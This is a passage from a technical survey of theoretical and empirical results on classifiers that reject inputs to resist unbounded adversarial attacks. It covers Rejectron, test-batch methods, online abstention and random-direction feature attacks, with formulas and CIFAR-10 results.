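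The factor of two does not help against an unbounded attack, because half of an unlimited distance is still unlimited. Under the scores used so far, such an attack reduces any useful classifier to 0%, with or without rejection, which is the basis of the 100% test. Two theoretical results nevertheless show that low error is possible against attackers who can move an input or its features any distance. Each changes the setup so that the 0% argument no longer applies.

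In the first setting, from *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020), the learner receives the attacker's inputs before deciding which to reject. It first trains a classifier h on n labelled examples. The attacker, who knows h and the whole algorithm, takes n normal test inputs and replaces any number of them with any inputs it chooses. The learner then receives this batch without labels and chooses which inputs to accept.

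Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for a second classifier c that agrees with h on all the training data but disagrees with h on accepted test inputs that make up more than a share b of the test batch. If it finds one, it rejects every input on which the two disagree and searches again. Otherwise, it stops. Each round rejects more than b of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/b rounds.

The guarantee covers two-class problems in which the true labelling rule belongs to a known class of classifiers. The size of that class enters through its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the wrongly labelled and accepted inputs make up at most b of the batch, and the algorithm would reject at most b of the original, normal test inputs, where

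b = √((2d/n) · ln 2n) + (1/n) · ln(1/δ).

The true rule agrees with h on the training data, since h makes no mistakes there. If accepted inputs that h mislabelled made up more than b of the batch, the true rule would itself be a suitable c, and the algorithm would not have stopped. The algorithm also rejects few normal test inputs, because it never rejects a training example and normal test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data.

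Suppose b is 5% and the batch has 10,000 inputs. An attacker who finds one image that h mislabels and submits it 1,000 times causes errors on 10% of the batch, and the algorithm must reject these copies before it can stop. If the attacker submits only 300 copies, the algorithm may accept all of them. The algorithm can reject any number of *altered* inputs.

The 0% argument does not apply to this result because of two assumptions, both of which are necessary. First, the learner chooses what to accept after the attacker has committed to a batch. If the rejection rule were fixed, the attacker could submit a single accepted error every time. Second, the score uses the true label of the submitted input instead of that of the original. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a normal picture of a dog, "dog" is a correct answer. The score from the earlier sections would count that answer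 as an error, and no rule could prevent it without rejecting normal pictures of dogs.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. With d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, b is about 5%. With d = 1,000,000 and n = 50,000, which is closer to a deep network trained on CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 21, and a limit above 1 guarantees nothing. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some of this data requirement is unavoidable. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples must grow with d/b², while ordinary learning needs only d/b. They also show that if the best available classifier mislabels 2% of inputs, no method can guarantee that both errors and rejections stay below 5%.

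*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of the method on deep networks with bounded attacks, and it did poorly. This version, URejectron, decides what to reject without using training labels. Its robust accuracy with rejection was 72.1% on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, but 14.5% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the best setting rejected nothing, and the others scored close to zero. These results don't contradict the theorem, because deep networks don't meet its conditions.

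### Combining the test batch with the margin rule

Palumbo and colleagues then combined access to the test batch with Tramèr's margin rule, for attackers limited to ε. Suppose the attacker moves x to z, and let m be the point a third of the way from x to z. The learner looks for a classifier whose label is constant within ε/3 of m, and it rejects z if any point within ε/3 of z has a different label. Since m and z are at most 2ε/3 apart, some point lies within ε/3 of both. If the classifier is correct at m and accepts z, that point has the same label as both m and z, so z is labeled correctly.

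This requires that some classifier be perfectly robust at 2ε/3, which is more than the ε/2 that rejection alone needs. In return, the proven bound on the number of training examples grows linearly with the VC dimension instead of exponentially. But the learner doesn't know where m is, so it has to make the label constant around every point where m could be, and it may find no classifier that does so.

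Their practical version trains on the training images and the unlabelled test images together, then rejects inputs with a different label within ε/4. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report these robust accuracies:

| Method | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.8% |
| Adversarial training with rejection | 63.4% |
| Best method with access to the test batch but no rejection | 54.1% |
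| Both combined | 73.9% |

They find it somewhat reassuring that 73.9% is below the 79% that Tramèr's check allows at this radius. But the check assumes a fixed classifier, and this one retrains on every batch, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. Another of their experiments gives 45.8% for an adversarially trained network with rejection under the same type of attack. This is far below the 63.4% in the table, and they don't explain the difference. The benefit of combining the two is therefore uncertain.

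Many systems have to answer each input as it arrives and can't wait for a batch. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) analyses this setting, building on work by Goel and colleagues. The attacker may insert any number of inputs into a stream of normal ones, and the learner finds out the correct label after each answer. A wrong answer always counts as an error, but a rejection counts only if the input was normal.

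A threshold on a line shows why this can work. The learner answers only outside the gap between the highest input known to be "dark" and the lowest known to be "light", so it never makes an error. Each inserted input comes with its correct label and can only narrow the gap. The t-th normal input has at most a 2/t probability of falling in the gap, so on average the learner rejects at most about 15 of the first 1,000 normal inputs. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives further upper and lower bounds for this problem. A deployed image classifier rarely learns the correct label after each answer, which limits how far these results apply to it.

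### Attackers who can't choose their direction

In the second result, the attacker can move a picture's *features* any distance, but only in directions drawn at random. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, meant this to model networks in which a tiny change to the picture can move the features a long way. They assume the correct label stays the same.

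A classifier without rejection does badly here, however well training separates the classes. In a ball in feature space so large that all the ordinary data lie near its centre, at least one class fills no more than half the volume. From almost any image of that class, a random direction therefore has a probability of nearly one half of leading to a point with another label. If the attacker may move both ways along a random line, a linear classifier fails almost every time, because the line crosses the boundary somewhere. Rejecting inputs close to the boundary doesn't help, since the attacker can go further.

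A distance from the training data does help. Balcan and colleagues give an input the label of its nearest training example in feature space, and reject it if that example is τ or more away. To cause an accepted error, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example from another class. If the nearest such example is at distance r, and τ is a tenth of r, a random line in two dimensions passes close enough to that example with a probability of 6.4%. In three dimensions the probability is 0.5%, and each further dimension lowers it by a factor of more than ten. For m training examples, n₂ feature dimensions and a random subspace of n₃ dimensions, the probability of an accepted error is at most

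m · (cτ / (r · √(1 − n₃/n₂)))^(n₂ − n₃),

where c is a constant and τ must be much smaller than r. The rule also rejects few clean images, provided that enough training examples lie close to nearly all of the normal data.

Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with 512 features and a random line for each attack. They could compute the attacker's best move exactly, so masked gradients did not affect the results. They also deleted any training example within distance σ of an example from another class. The table shows the results for features learned with labels.

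| Classifier | Clean, rejected | Clean, mislabelled | Accepted error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no rejection | 0% | 5.6% | 100.0% |
| τ = 2, nothing deleted | 0.0% | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| τ = 2, σ = 1.8 | 0.1% | 5.6% | 22.0% |
| τ = 2, σ = 2 | 3.3% | 4.1% | 4.8% |
| τ = 3, σ = 3 | 10.6% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

The best trade-off, at τ = σ = 2, has a robust error with rejection of at most 8.1%. But this result depends heavily on deleting awkward training examples and on using features that keep the classes apart. With features learned without labels, the same setting rejected 49.9% of clean images. Some examples of different classes are also too close together in real features to meet the theorem's condition, as the 33.4% in the second row shows.

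The 0% argument doesn't apply to this result because the attacker can't choose the direction. An attacker who could choose it would move the features exactly onto those of a training example from another class, and the rule would accept them because the distance would be zero. The guarantee tolerates some bias in the draw. If no subspace is more than κ times as likely as under a uniform draw, the limit on the error grows by roughly a factor of κ. Balcan and colleagues suggest that changes in brightness, contrast or rotation may resemble their model. A white-box attack that uses gradients does not, because the attacker can use them to find changes to the picture that move its features towards another class. Zimmermann and colleagues' feature-matching attack defeated a detector in this way.
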